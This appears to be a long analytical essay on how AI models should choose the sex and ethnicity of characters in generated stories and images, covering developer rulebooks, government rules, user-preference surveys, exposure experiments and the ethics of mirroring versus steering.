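The October 2025 version of the Spec ranked instructions by authority and put many defaults at the lowest level, called guidelines, which context alone can override (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz reports that guidelines still work this way. This bears directly on Gemini's mistake. If the model recognised what the date implied, a request for "a German soldier in 1943" would override a guideline to show a range of people, even if the user didn't mention ethnicity.

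OpenAI has also given a reason for not imposing its own ideals on users. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, it wrote that if its models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An earlier OpenAI announcement endorsed people's freedom to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". In both passages, OpenAI defends users' freedom to get what they ask for. This offers little guidance when a user hasn't specified the plumber's sex, because the model has to choose one or write around it.

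### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its current style of rulebook, a constitution for its model Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's rulebook as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed about politics, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. The constitution describes creative work as valuable, including work on dark themes, and counts needless refusals to engage with fiction as a fault. It also warns that people sometimes use a story as cover for a harmful request. Neither the constitution nor OpenAI's published changes specify what mix of sexes or ethnic groups invented characters should have.

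The constitution comes closer to the subject in its discussion of pluralism, where Anthropic wants Claude to be "wary of homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity". Read broadly, this standard would count against concentrated output, such as a model setting half of its stories in a lighthouse, whatever the sex of the keeper. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than half of its stories in Hamilton and Mimno's study the same title, but it came out before Anthropic published this text, so its stories are not a fair test of the standard.

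Both rulebooks have a more basic limitation as guides to who appears in stories, because they describe how a model should behave in a single conversation, and a target distribution exists only across many conversations. A model could follow either rulebook every time and still make every plumber a man. A developer who wanted a particular mix would have to specify it separately and count characters across many stories to check it.

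### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. Its opening cites the Gemini pictures as a reason for acting, without naming Google. The order sets two conditions for these purchases, and they differ in how far they apply to fiction.

The truth-seeking condition requires models to be truthful when a prompt seeks "factual information or analysis". A prompt for a story about an invented plumber seeks neither, so the condition does not apply to ordinary stories. A request for an accurate scene from the Second World War might be borderline.

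The condition on ideological neutrality has no such limit. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. The order's opening also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it associates with diversity, equity and inclusion. On a natural reading, a policy of making 40% of fictional plumbers women could fall under the neutrality condition.

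The word "intentionally" makes the origin of a default important. A company might have to disclose or drop the 40% if it came from company policy, but the same figure would be much harder to call intentional if it came from raters who happened to like the stories. The order also doesn't adopt labour statistics as the neutral standard, so training a model to make 3.1% of its plumbers women could count either as neutral or as another intentional judgement about representation.

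The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told agencies in December 2025 guidance to write the two conditions into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and descriptions of the model. The guidance contains no test that counts characters in stories. Under the order, a vendor can meet its duty to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and the budget office must avoid requiring model weights where practicable.

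These rules apply through federal contracts, so a company can sell the public a model with different defaults. But it may prefer to maintain one version, in which case the rules could change the stories that everyone gets. It is hard to predict in which direction. A cautious company might remove its instructions about representation, which would leave whatever default its data and raters had produced.

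### China's rules on generated content

China's rules are much broader because they apply to services offered to the public. A draft from April 2023 said generated content should reflect the "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes harmony, equality and patriotism. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, instead require providers and users to uphold these values. They also prohibit content such as incitement to undermine the state.

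The measures have no general exemption for fiction. Separate state rules on publishing, film-making and artistic creation take precedence where they exist, but a bedtime story written by a chatbot still counts as generated content. Another article encourages, but does not require, content that is positive, healthy and uplifting. A cautious provider might respond by training its model to avoid bleak endings or corrupt officials.

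The measures are less specific about who appears in generated content. They require providers to take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and other characteristics, including when they select training data. They don't specify whether a model should do this by matching the workforce, giving each group an equal share or using some other standard, so a provider could defend showing women as 3% of plumbers because it is accurate, or as 50% because it is fair.

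A wholesome plot from a Chinese model is not by itself evidence of official influence. GPT-4o-mini, which was under no such rule, wrote about villagers restoring harmony through a festival. In Russell and colleagues' comparison of plots, which included the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, the average model differed more from human authors than the models typically did from one another. But the researchers did not look for official values, and a comparison of stories about politics could give a different result.

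### How much of today's shift is intended

Image generators have left an unusually good record of their developers' intentions, partly because their failures were easy to see. A language model's output can change just as much without producing an error as obvious as a historically inaccurate picture of a Viking. If a company steers a model's stories by writing example answers, there is also no rewritten prompt to read.

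The companies may have policies that their rulebooks don't mention. OpenAI stated in the October 2025 Model Spec that the public version might not include every detail, though it was consistent with how the company wanted its models to behave. Instructions to the people who write or rate example stories could contain details that the Spec leaves out. The companies' past efforts to diversify images also don't show that they are doing the same for text. Audits of text models have found some patterns, such as the near absence of Black workers from most occupations, that are the opposite of what OpenAI and Google said they wanted from their image generators.

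Even a published aim is weak evidence of what caused a particular default. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its new rulebook. DALL-E 3 drew 20 successful people as young white men more than a year and a half after OpenAI publicly said it wanted more variety.

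## Surveys and exposure experiments: what people want and how outputs affect them

A developer choosing a default mix could start by asking users which mix they find appropriate. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 people in the United States this question, using a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity.

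Participants first estimated how many people out of ten are men or women in each of six roles: chief executive, firefighter, nurse, kindergartner (apparently meaning a kindergarten teacher), terrorist and thief. Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people in ten suffer from depression, disguised the purpose. Each participant then looked at 11 AI-generated images for one of the roles. Every image showed ten people, with anywhere from zero to ten women, and the participant judged which mix was appropriate.

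The table compares each participant's choice with their own estimate. The rows do not add up to 100% because the table leaves out participants who estimated an equal split or named the wrong majority.

| Role | Average estimate of men | Chose their own estimate | Chose a smaller majority | Chose an equal split | Reversed the majority | Chose a larger majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
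| Chief executive | 80% | 18% | 43% | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% | 32% | 14% | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| Nurse | 24% | 26% | 29% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| Kindergartner | 21% | 30% | 21% | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 85% | 24% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| Thief | 73% | 26% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 31% |

For every role, the sex that people estimated to be the majority, on average, was also the majority in their average choice. Men and women answered much alike, as did people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes. Whether a role was admirable or criminal, or dominated by men or women, made no consistent difference. The largest gaps between choice and estimate were for chief executives and nurses. Both sexes wanted the share of chief executives who are male to be about 14 points lower than they estimated. Men wanted the male share of nurses to be 9 points higher than they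 estimated, and women wanted it 12 points higher.

Richter and colleagues conclude that users want images to match the statistics. Only 5% of participants chose an equal split, which is strong evidence against making it the default for every role. The evidence for exact matching is weaker. Overall, 26% chose exactly the share they had estimated, and another third were off by one person in ten, perhaps because they had forgotten one of their 15 earlier answers. But of the people asked about chief executives, 64% wanted a smaller share of men than they had estimated. After adjusting for the kind of role, participants who estimated ten points more men wanted only about 4.5 points more in the images.

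Participants' estimates can also differ from the real figures. On average, they thought 20% of chief executives were women and wanted women to make up about 34% of those shown in the images. The actual share among US chief executives is 33%, so a generator that matched the labour statistics would have produced almost the share they wanted, though many would have thought the images were idealised. Richter and colleagues mention a different figure, about 10%, for the 500 largest US companies. They did not tell participants any real figures, so it is unclear whether people want the true share or the share they believe is true.

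### General principles and particular pictures

The answer depends heavily on how researchers ask. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, had about 525 US participants choose a general policy for how an image generator should show men and women at work:

- 44% chose accurate shares, even where these reflect existing disparities.
- 32.4% chose equal numbers.
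- 18.3% said it didn't matter.
- 4% chose showing more women than men if this helps to reduce inequality.
- 1.3% chose exaggerating the existing disparities.

Support for equal numbers was more than six times as high as in Richter and colleagues' survey. One likely reason is that people asked about a general policy don't have to look at ten firefighters, five of whom are women. Richter and colleagues also counted only an exact 5–5 split as equal, so someone who wanted four women among ten chief executives was put in another category.

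The opposite happened with exaggeration. Hardly anyone supported it as a policy, but between 12% and 37% of Richter and colleagues' participants, depending on the role, chose an image that was more one-sided than their own estimate. Some had probably misremembered their estimate, but 14% of all participants chose an image with only the majority sex even though they had estimated that the role included both sexes. Richter and colleagues suggest that these people wanted a typical firefighter or nurse and were not thinking about the population.

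Preferences may also depend on what people have just seen. Sim and colleagues' participants used a simulated image generator before answering. Women who had seen only pictures of objects most often chose accurate shares of men and women. Women who had seen equal numbers of men and women, or pictures that reversed the usual stereotypes, most often chose equal numbers. Men's choices did not change detectably. A survey taken after a developer changes its defaults could therefore find more support for the new mix than one taken before.

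Richter and colleagues acknowledge that even a stable majority would not settle which default is right. They add that people might change their answers after thinking about the principles behind each option. They want developers who depart from what users expect to state their value judgements openly.

### Whether people recognise themselves

An image generator can show every group in the right proportion and still depict its members in ways they reject. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, studied this with the openly available Stable Diffusion. They showed 133 online participants 50 of its images of "a person". Each participant picked 20 and ranked them from most to least like what they had expected. The researchers also used each image's average similarity to the other 49 as a measure of how typical it was.

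The image that participants most often placed near the top was only the 40th most typical for the model, and they usually placed the third most typical near the bottom. This suggests that the images most typical for the model were far from what users expected a person to look like. But only 19 of the 133 participants put even that top image in the first two rows, so they had no common expectation for a developer to match.

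Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users, who looked at images of people of their own gender or nationality, such as "a woman from Egypt". Many felt underrepresented or were angry about the stereotypes. Non-binary people and people of colour in the US were among those who reported most of the harm. The interviews included no more than two people from any country, so they can identify complaints but not measure how common those complaints are.

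In another interview study, people often recognised stereotyped images more readily than the varied ones they said they wanted. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, asked 17 people to describe what they imagined for prompts such as "a photo of a French person". The researchers then showed participants images from the original prompts and from versions rewritten to reduce stereotypes. The original images of "a beautiful person" were mostly of light-skinned women with Western features. One participant thought they fitted the prompt, but preferred the more varied set after seeing it.

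Rewriting the prompts also made the pictures less specific. For "a Bangladeshi person", cityscapes and corporate offices replaced markets and rural scenes. Barve and colleagues recruited their 17 participants on Reddit, and only two were White, so the sample was too small and unrepresentative to show how many users share these views.

The images people choose from a generator also depend partly on what it shows them. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. The more stereotypical images a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one. Chance explains some of this, since a person picking at random from four images, three of them stereotypical, would choose a stereotypical one 75% of the time. Telling people about the stereotypes did not stop them from choosing ones they considered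 harmless, though it could make them avoid harmful ones. A company that used its users' choices to set a default would therefore partly be measuring the effects of its existing default.

### Effects on beliefs about groups

Generated pictures can change people's estimates of what a group is like, at least for a few minutes. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), from New York University Abu Dhabi, reports four preregistered experiments with US residents. One group saw six faces from Stable Diffusion's usual output, and another saw six from a more varied set made by a modified version. Both groups answered questions about each face and then estimated a percentage. A third group, of 135 people for each question, gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

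| Percentage to estimate | Usual pictures | Inclusive pictures | Change after usual pictures | Change after inclusive pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White people in an occupation such as journalism | All White | One from each of six racial groups | Not significant | Lower |
| Men in an occupation such as accountancy | All men | Half men | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | All bearded | Varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
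| Middle Eastern women with head coverings | All covered | Half covered | Higher | Lower |

Labelling the pictures as an artist's work instead of an AI's made no significant difference. AlDahoul and colleagues report the direction and significance of these changes in the text but show their size only in a chart. They planned for samples large enough to detect a medium effect, about half a standard deviation. They asked for the estimate right after the sixth picture and report no follow-up, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasted.

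AlDahoul and colleagues call a lower percentage a reduction in bias, whatever the true figure is, which is questionable for questions with factual answers. Only one in six journalists in the inclusive images was White, far below the White share of the US population, so relying on those pictures could make someone's estimate less accurate. The results are better evidence that people's estimates move towards the pictures they have seen than that bias falls. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports results in the same direction for images from popular media.

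In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a similar effect with 100 participants and a different task. In each trial, participants saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. At first they chose the White man 32% of the time. After viewing Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were White men, they chose White men significantly more often. People who viewed abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. The pictures overrepresented White men, since only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race.

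Accurate output can improve people's judgements in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right and compared their answers with an algorithm's. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while an algorithm biased to the right raised their estimates. Participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the two had equal influence. This is some support for matching real shares if people also treat generated characters as information about the world, but estimating dots is a very different task from reading about a character.

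### Smaller and failed effects

People's automatic associations seem to be harder to change than their estimates. In three experiments with 1,881 participants in total, Sim and colleagues measured how strongly people linked men with brilliance, using a test of how quickly they sorted words. Everyone who used the simulated generator saw pictures of neutral objects, and some also saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations. In the counter-stereotypical version, for example, every physicist was a woman and every nurse was a man.

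In the first experiment, participants linked men with brilliance less strongly after seeing the counter-stereotypical pictures than after seeing neutral objects alone. The difference was small, at 0.29 standard deviations. In the second experiment it was 0.13 and not statistically significant, although the counter-stereotypical group scored slightly lower than people who had used no generator. In the third it was 0.08 in the opposite direction. The average of these three comparisons is about 0.11, and its margin of error just includes zero.

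Sim and colleagues suggest that the third experiment may have failed because it took place in February 2025, when participants may have been tired of news about diversity policies. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the earlier effects were small and uncertain.

In the first experiment, stereotypical pictures did not detectably strengthen the link, perhaps because it was already strong, and pictures with equal numbers of men and women did not detectably weaken it. None of the versions changed what participants openly said about men, women and brilliance. An equal split may therefore influence viewers less than its supporters or critics expect, though this was a single short session.

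Earlier experiments with image searches also had mixed results. According to Sim and colleagues, Vlasceanu and Amodio found that people who had seen stereotypical search results favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who had seen less stereotypical ones, but also found cases in which stereotypical output did not change people's thinking. Guilbeault and colleagues linked stereotypical Google images to greater gender bias, both stated and implicit.

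Most of this evidence comes from pictures, and much of it concerns occupations. Text can influence judgements too. In *Stereotypical Bias Amplification, and Reversal, in an Experimental Model of Human Interaction* (2025), 782 participants gave their first impressions of people's characters. ChatGPT's suggestions of stereotypically male or female traits strongly influenced these impressions, even without any explanation. But a suggestion about the person being judged is more like advice than fiction, and none of these experiments tested the effect of reading many stories with the same sort of hero.

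### Expert and general readers of fiction

For fiction, the best evidence about preferences concerns style, and the results depend on who the readers are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words by people and by AI models, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors. The human writers had trained in graduate creative writing programmes. The readers were 28 people with the same training, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Neither group knew who or what had written each excerpt.

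At first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and examples in the prompt. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. They report the odds of the AI excerpt winning relative to those of the human excerpt, so an odds ratio above 1 means the AI excerpt was more likely to win. The table also gives the approximate percentage of comparisons that the AI excerpt won.

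| What readers judged | Expert readers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match to the author's style, prompt only | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Writing quality, prompt only | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Match to the author's style, after training on the author | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Writing quality, after training on the author | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

When the AI was only prompted, general readers and experts would have led a developer to opposite conclusions about quality. Preference tuning on their judgements could produce very different models. Suppose a starting model produced the AI's style and the human writers' style equally often. Under the theoretical optimum for preference tuning at β = 0.1, training on the general readers' judgements would raise the AI's style to about 95% of outputs, while training on the experts' judgements would nearly eliminate it.

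The general readers also disagreed a great deal, which the 57% figure doesn't show. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.41 for writing quality with prompts alone, and the general readers only 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes, though careless answers could have contributed. A single default would not suit readers with such diverse tastes equally well, even if most slightly preferred it.

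Training the model on an author's books reversed the experts' judgement, so they probably objected to the usual style of chatbot prose rather than to machine writing itself. A detector identified 97% of the excerpts produced by prompting alone as AI-generated, but only 3% of those written after training. Clichés partly explained why the experts disliked text that the detector could recognise, and this effect almost disappeared after training.

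The study doesn't show whom readers want stories to be about, because the prompts specified the content in detail. It also can't show whether readers mind repeated plots, because they saw only two excerpts at a time. To find out, researchers would have to show people several batches of stories, all generated from the same open prompt, and ask which batch they prefer.

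## Ethical argument: mirroring, steering and declared targets

A default that users like can still mislead people or treat a group unfairly, so developers have to decide whether to provide it. Most ethical arguments about this decision support either mirroring or steering. Mirroring means matching a model's default output to an existing human distribution, such as a country's workforce or its residents. Steering means choosing a mix for its expected effects, even if no population has that mix. Neither position justifies an unintended shift in the model's output.

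### Mirroring and false beliefs

One argument for mirroring is that people learn from what they read and see. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, people's estimates of who does a job moved towards what they had just seen in pictures. If generated people affect beliefs, they should at least leave those beliefs accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues note that design researchers and product teams already use generated personas. Suppose a company designing an app for truck drivers asks a model to invent 20 customers and gets ten women. The company may then greatly overestimate how many of its customers are women and plan accordingly.

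In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) reject accuracy as the main ethical standard for depicting social groups, but they accept that a developer would have to weigh the benefits of idealised output against reliability and trust.

The argument from accuracy supports matching the world rather than the training corpus. Zheng and colleagues point out that a record of who lives in a country and a record of how its media have portrayed people can cover the same population. A developer who uses the media record as a target commits to repeating past choices about whom to portray. Models also don't reliably reproduce their training data. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) cites a case in which a model trained on pictures that were 51.4% male generated pictures that were 54.2% male.

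### Mirroring as a limit on companies

Mirroring also appeals to people who don't want a few companies to decide who appears in fiction. Suppose a billion people each ask the same chatbot for one story a year. If the developer raises the share of women among main characters by one percentage point, ten million stories change. Developers' ideals also may not represent their users. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which language models' perspectives often skewed male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. With mirroring, outsiders can check the model against a government table whose figures the company can't change.

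But the company can still choose which population's base rates to use. Zheng and colleagues list several populations that a model's characters might represent, each suited to a different use.

| Population | Use that could justify it |
| --- | --- |
| Residents of a place | Present-day characters in that place |
| Citizens | Civic or national representation |
| The intended audience | Material aimed at particular readers |
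| Speakers of a language | Material for a language or cultural community |
| People exposed to the system | Judging one particular product |
| People who now do the job | Workforce simulation or historical reconstruction |

For US plumbers, the target is 3.1% women if it is based on the people who do the job and 49.8% if it is based on residents, and a company could call either one mirroring.

Zheng and colleagues use a country's residents as the target for present-day characters. They reason that a prompt naming a country refers to a society, and that every member of that society should count equally unless someone gives a reason for treating them differently, so plumbers and chief executives have the same target. They reject workforce figures because schooling, barriers to entry, hiring practices and discrimination all affect who gets a job, and the figures can't show which of these causes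 should also affect who gets a part in a story.

Someone could object that "a plumber in the United States" names a job as well as a country, so the relevant population is plumbers. Zheng and colleagues concede that the wording alone doesn't require their reading, and that other constructions may be defensible.

The choice of target can affect a model's score as much as the model's behaviour does. Zheng and colleagues had six recent models invent characters in 12 geographic settings and state each one's ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, among other attributes. They scored the results from 0 (a perfect match with the target) to 1 (no overlap). Scoring the same characters against an equal split instead of residents' shares changed the score for each combination of setting, role and format by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

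### Whether accuracy entrenches injustice

The main moral objection to mirroring is that an accurate picture of an unjust society can help keep it unjust. Engelmann and Susser take an example from Safiya Noble, who found that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. The results were roughly accurate for the United States at the time, but they arguably reinforced an association between women and lower-status work.

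Engelmann and Susser propose a different standard, "parity of participation", which they take from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. It holds that a just society lets all its adult members deal with one another as peers. An inaccurate depiction is unjust if it lowers a group's standing, and an accurate one can be unjust for the same reason. This standard is difficult for a developer to apply because it produces no percentage. Fraser writes that parity "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method", and Engelmann and Susser conclude that the public has to argue about it case by case.

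A defender of mirroring can reply that idealised output may also protect injustice by hiding it. If every engineering team in the stories people read is half women, complaints about hiring may start to seem exaggerated. Van der Linden and colleagues similarly warn that making segregated occupations look balanced can obscure deeper disparities.

Both effects are plausible, but the exposure experiments can't show which is larger, because no participant had to choose a career or decide whether to support a reform.

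### Steering and the freedom of fiction

Supporters of steering can point out that some default is unavoidable. If a prompt doesn't specify a character's sex, the model must either assign one or avoid mentioning it, and Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding it can erase women. Developers therefore have good reason to choose the default consciously. But they could consciously choose to mirror the workforce, so supporters of steering need a further argument for an ideal.

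A story about one woman plumber isn't a claim about other plumbers, so accuracy matters less in fiction than in answers to factual questions. It still matters somewhat, because a thousand stories can together give readers an impression of plumbers in general.

The freedom also shrinks when a request refers to real events. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* cites Gemini's images of Black German soldiers as an example of a conflict between fairness and factual integrity. Someone who asks for a picture of the Second World War is partly asking what it looked like. The same paper argues that the case for equal representation is stronger where men and women each make up about half the population, particularly in well-paid and leadership roles.

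### Children's stories and hidden persuasion

The case for steering is especially strong for young children, who are still learning what men and women do. Finkley and colleagues note that parents already read their children stories from Gemini Storybook, a Google tool that writes and illustrates ten-page books. Existing children's books would be a poor guide for such a tool. Finkley and colleagues cite research by McCabe and colleagues, which found that female human characters became steadily more common in these books during the 20th century, but female animals did not. A model that mirrored those books would pass the imbalance on to another generation.

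A similar argument applies to adults. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that people who don't see people like themselves in a profession are less likely to think they could enter it, and that role models who defy a stereotype can increase motivation and confidence. This evidence doesn't show whether an invented engineer in a chatbot's story would have the same effect.

If stories can have these effects, steering them is a form of persuasion. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that biased portrayals may subtly shape users' attitudes when the output seems authoritative or expressive. The concern applies to well-meant portrayals too. A parent who asks for a story about a bear may get a lesson about gender that they didn't request. Human authors also have opinions, but readers can see who wrote a book and choose one by someone else.

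Publishing the policy would answer much of this objection. A developer could announce that when users don't specify a hero's gender, half of the heroes are girls, and parents who disliked this could ask for something else or use another product. Without an announcement, parents would struggle to detect the policy from a handful of stories. *The Ethics of Generative AI* is more optimistic, noting that a wide range of users can test generated output and contest it. Such testing works best when some users generate many stories and publish the counts.

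### Tokenism and uniformity

Steering can also increase a group's numbers without improving how the group is portrayed. Van der Linden and colleagues mention "diversity washing", in which an organisation signals inclusiveness that its real proportions don't support. Fraser argues that a culture can lower a group's standing by burdening its members with too much difference or by ignoring what is distinctive about them. A story overemphasises difference if every scene with a woman plumber is about her being a woman in a man's trade. It may ignore what is distinctive if a Bangladeshi character has nothing Bangladeshi except a name.

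This objection means that a developer who steers by headcount alone may not achieve the purpose that justified steering. It doesn't favour mirroring, since a model could match the workforce exactly and still write caricatures.

The objection about uniformity is harder to answer. A novelist's ideals reach readers who also read other novelists, whereas one chatbot may write for people in most countries. Switching to another company's model may not help, because competing models often have similar defaults. Sorensen and colleagues cite research linking such algorithmic monocultures to greater unfairness.

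A developer can reduce uniformity by aiming for a broad mix of characters instead of one favoured kind, and by setting different targets for different countries, but it would still be choosing every target. Mirroring has the same problem if every user receives characters in American proportions.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A model could also respond to disagreement by representing more than one view. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways to do this:

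- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.
- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a perspective or attribute when someone specifies it.

They developed these definitions mainly for questions about opinions and values, and each needs some adjustment for fiction.

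Distributional pluralism is the closest to mirroring, but it matches the answers people would give. For a story about a plumber, this means matching the stories people would write, which may include a larger or smaller share of women than the trade does. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has such data for many open-ended requests. They also note that a harmful opinion would appear as often as people hold it, and ask who the target population should be for a general chatbot. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that structural inequality often shapes the distribution. Matching it can therefore look neutral while hiding how the pattern arose.

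Overton pluralism suits advice, where a user may benefit from hearing several defensible answers. It requires judging which answers are reasonable, and a bad judgement can give a fringe view equal standing. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several such answers on its own. An earlier system used a main model, several community-specific models, and another model to merge their answers.

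A single story about a plumber can't be Overton pluralistic about its hero, because it has to give that hero one particular set of traits. The model could instead offer three short premises with different heroes and let the user choose. This would make the choice visible but add a step that many users wouldn't want.

Steerable pluralism lets users choose which perspective a model reflects, if training hasn't weakened the model's ability to follow such requests. Somebody still has to decide which requests to refuse. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad labels, such as a nationality, can produce stereotypes. Steering also doesn't settle what the model should do when a user specifies nothing.

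### Making the target an explicit input

Nizam and Davis treat the target as a setting that users can choose and others can inspect. Their method, target-based prompting, surrounds an ordinary image generator with a system that works as follows:

1. The user asks for a picture of, say, a doctor and chooses a target.
2. If the target depends on statistics, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) returns a list of groups with their shares, its sources and a confidence score.
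3. The system writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures between them. In one example the shares are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, so a batch of 100 would contain 55, 20, 6 and 19 pictures.
4. The system saves the target, prompts, sources and confidence score in a file, so that anyone with access can compare the result with what the user requested.

Dividing up the batch prevents a failure of systems that only add descriptions to prompts. Nizam and Davis tested an earlier method of this kind, EntiGen, and found that 77% to 93% of the people it generated had dark skin when the target was a third. They suggest this happens because captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has little.

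With an equal split as the target, their own system raised the share of people shown in high-status jobs who had one of the two darkest of six skin types from under 2% to 30%. Across high-, middle- and low-status jobs, the average error relative to that target fell by 77% on the main image generator and by 69% to 91% on three others.

These results show that the system can produce a requested mix of skin tones reasonably well. They are weaker evidence that it can match labour statistics, which classify people by race or ethnicity. Nizam and Davis declined to infer race from faces, so for those targets they measured only whether skin tones moved in the expected direction. They also didn't check whether changing the description of a person altered the clothing or setting.

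A chatbot that writes one story at a time would need a small change, such as drawing the hero's sex at random from the declared probabilities before the model starts writing. With a target of 40% women, about 40% of the plumbers across all users' stories would be women.

Publishing a target gives critics something specific to challenge, but it doesn't make the target good. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that someone could use their system to exclude a group. Zheng and colleagues add that a declared purpose can be strategic. For example, a company whose model wrote only about male chief executives could claim afterwards that it had been simulating the workforce.

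### Who decides when the user does not

Most people who want a story will never open a settings page, so somebody else must choose the target for them. Nizam and Davis's experiments used global statistics by default where available. The language model therefore chose the groups as well as the figures, and they warn that both its sources and its training data may be biased. When its confidence in the statistics was too low, the system used an equal split across the six skin types, which Nizam and Davis had chosen.

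They also set some statistics aside on moral grounds. For "a person suspected of a crime", they used an equal split instead of US arrest records because arrests partly reflect policing patterns. Many people would agree with that decision, but the same reasoning could rule out workforce statistics, since hiring patterns affect those. A system that lets users define fairness still includes its designers' view of which facts are acceptable to use.

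Technical research often leaves this question open. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) shows how to measure the share of men and women among the heroes of generated sitcoms, but says only that "one could argue" for an equal split as the fair target. Dierking and colleagues say that a narrow default should be only a starting point that users can override. The option to override protects users who know what they want and say so, but does less for those who never notice the default.

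Engelmann and Susser want the public to decide. They warn that consultation can be a token exercise, because the company may choose the participants, limit the questions and ignore the answers. They also doubt that any group has a single authentic image for its members to approve, since people within it disagree and groups change. Averaging their views could strengthen the image held by the most powerful members.

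The number of decisions is also a practical obstacle. Setting the share of women in each of 100 occupations in 100 countries would take 10,000 decisions, even before considering ethnicity or age. A public process could more realistically settle a few general rules, such as matching a country's residents unless the prompt implies another population or the user sets a target. The developer would then apply the rules and publish the resulting mix.

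### Four prompts

The table compares these positions on particular requests. In it, mirroring means matching the population that best fits the request, and steering means pursuing a social aim such as equality.

| Request | Mirroring | Steering | Use of a declared target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bedtime story | Depends on whether the standard is residents or existing stories | At least half the heroes are girls | Parents can see the default and change it |
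| German soldiers in 1943 | The army of that time | The army of that time | Separates history from deliberate invention |
| 500 synthetic survey respondents | The surveyed population, including its opinions | No ideal mix, though a small group may need extra respondents | Allows the researcher to correct for those extra respondents |
| A nurse for a recruitment leaflet | Usually a woman | Someone from a group the employer wants to attract | The employer states its purpose |

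The positions lead to the same answer on the soldiers, because the aim of showing the diversity of today's society doesn't apply to an army of 1943. A user who explicitly wants an alternative history can ask for one. The danger is a rule that ignores the date. If the language model in Nizam and Davis's system had too little confidence in its figures for the German army, the equal split would give a third of the soldiers the two darkest skin types. The picture would be as wrong as Gemini's, although the record would show exactly where the error came from.

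The survey respondents are the clearest case for mirroring. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations and piloting surveys. Suppose 90% of a country belongs to a group in which 30% support a new law, and 10% belongs to a group in which 80% do. A proportional sample of 500 would contain 175 supporters, or 35%. A sample split equally between the two groups would contain 275, or 55%. If every respondent came from the larger group and held its majority opinion, none would support the law.

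A researcher might still want an equal split, because the proportional sample contains only 50 people from the smaller group. Equal splits are common in real surveys, and the researcher can recover the 35% by weighting the groups at 90% and 10%. That requires knowing what mix the model used, so an undisclosed adjustment for fairness would distort the result. Even a survey with the right proportions would be misleading if the simulated people were caricatures, and Engelmann and Susser cite evidence that models asked to speak as members of a group can produce them.

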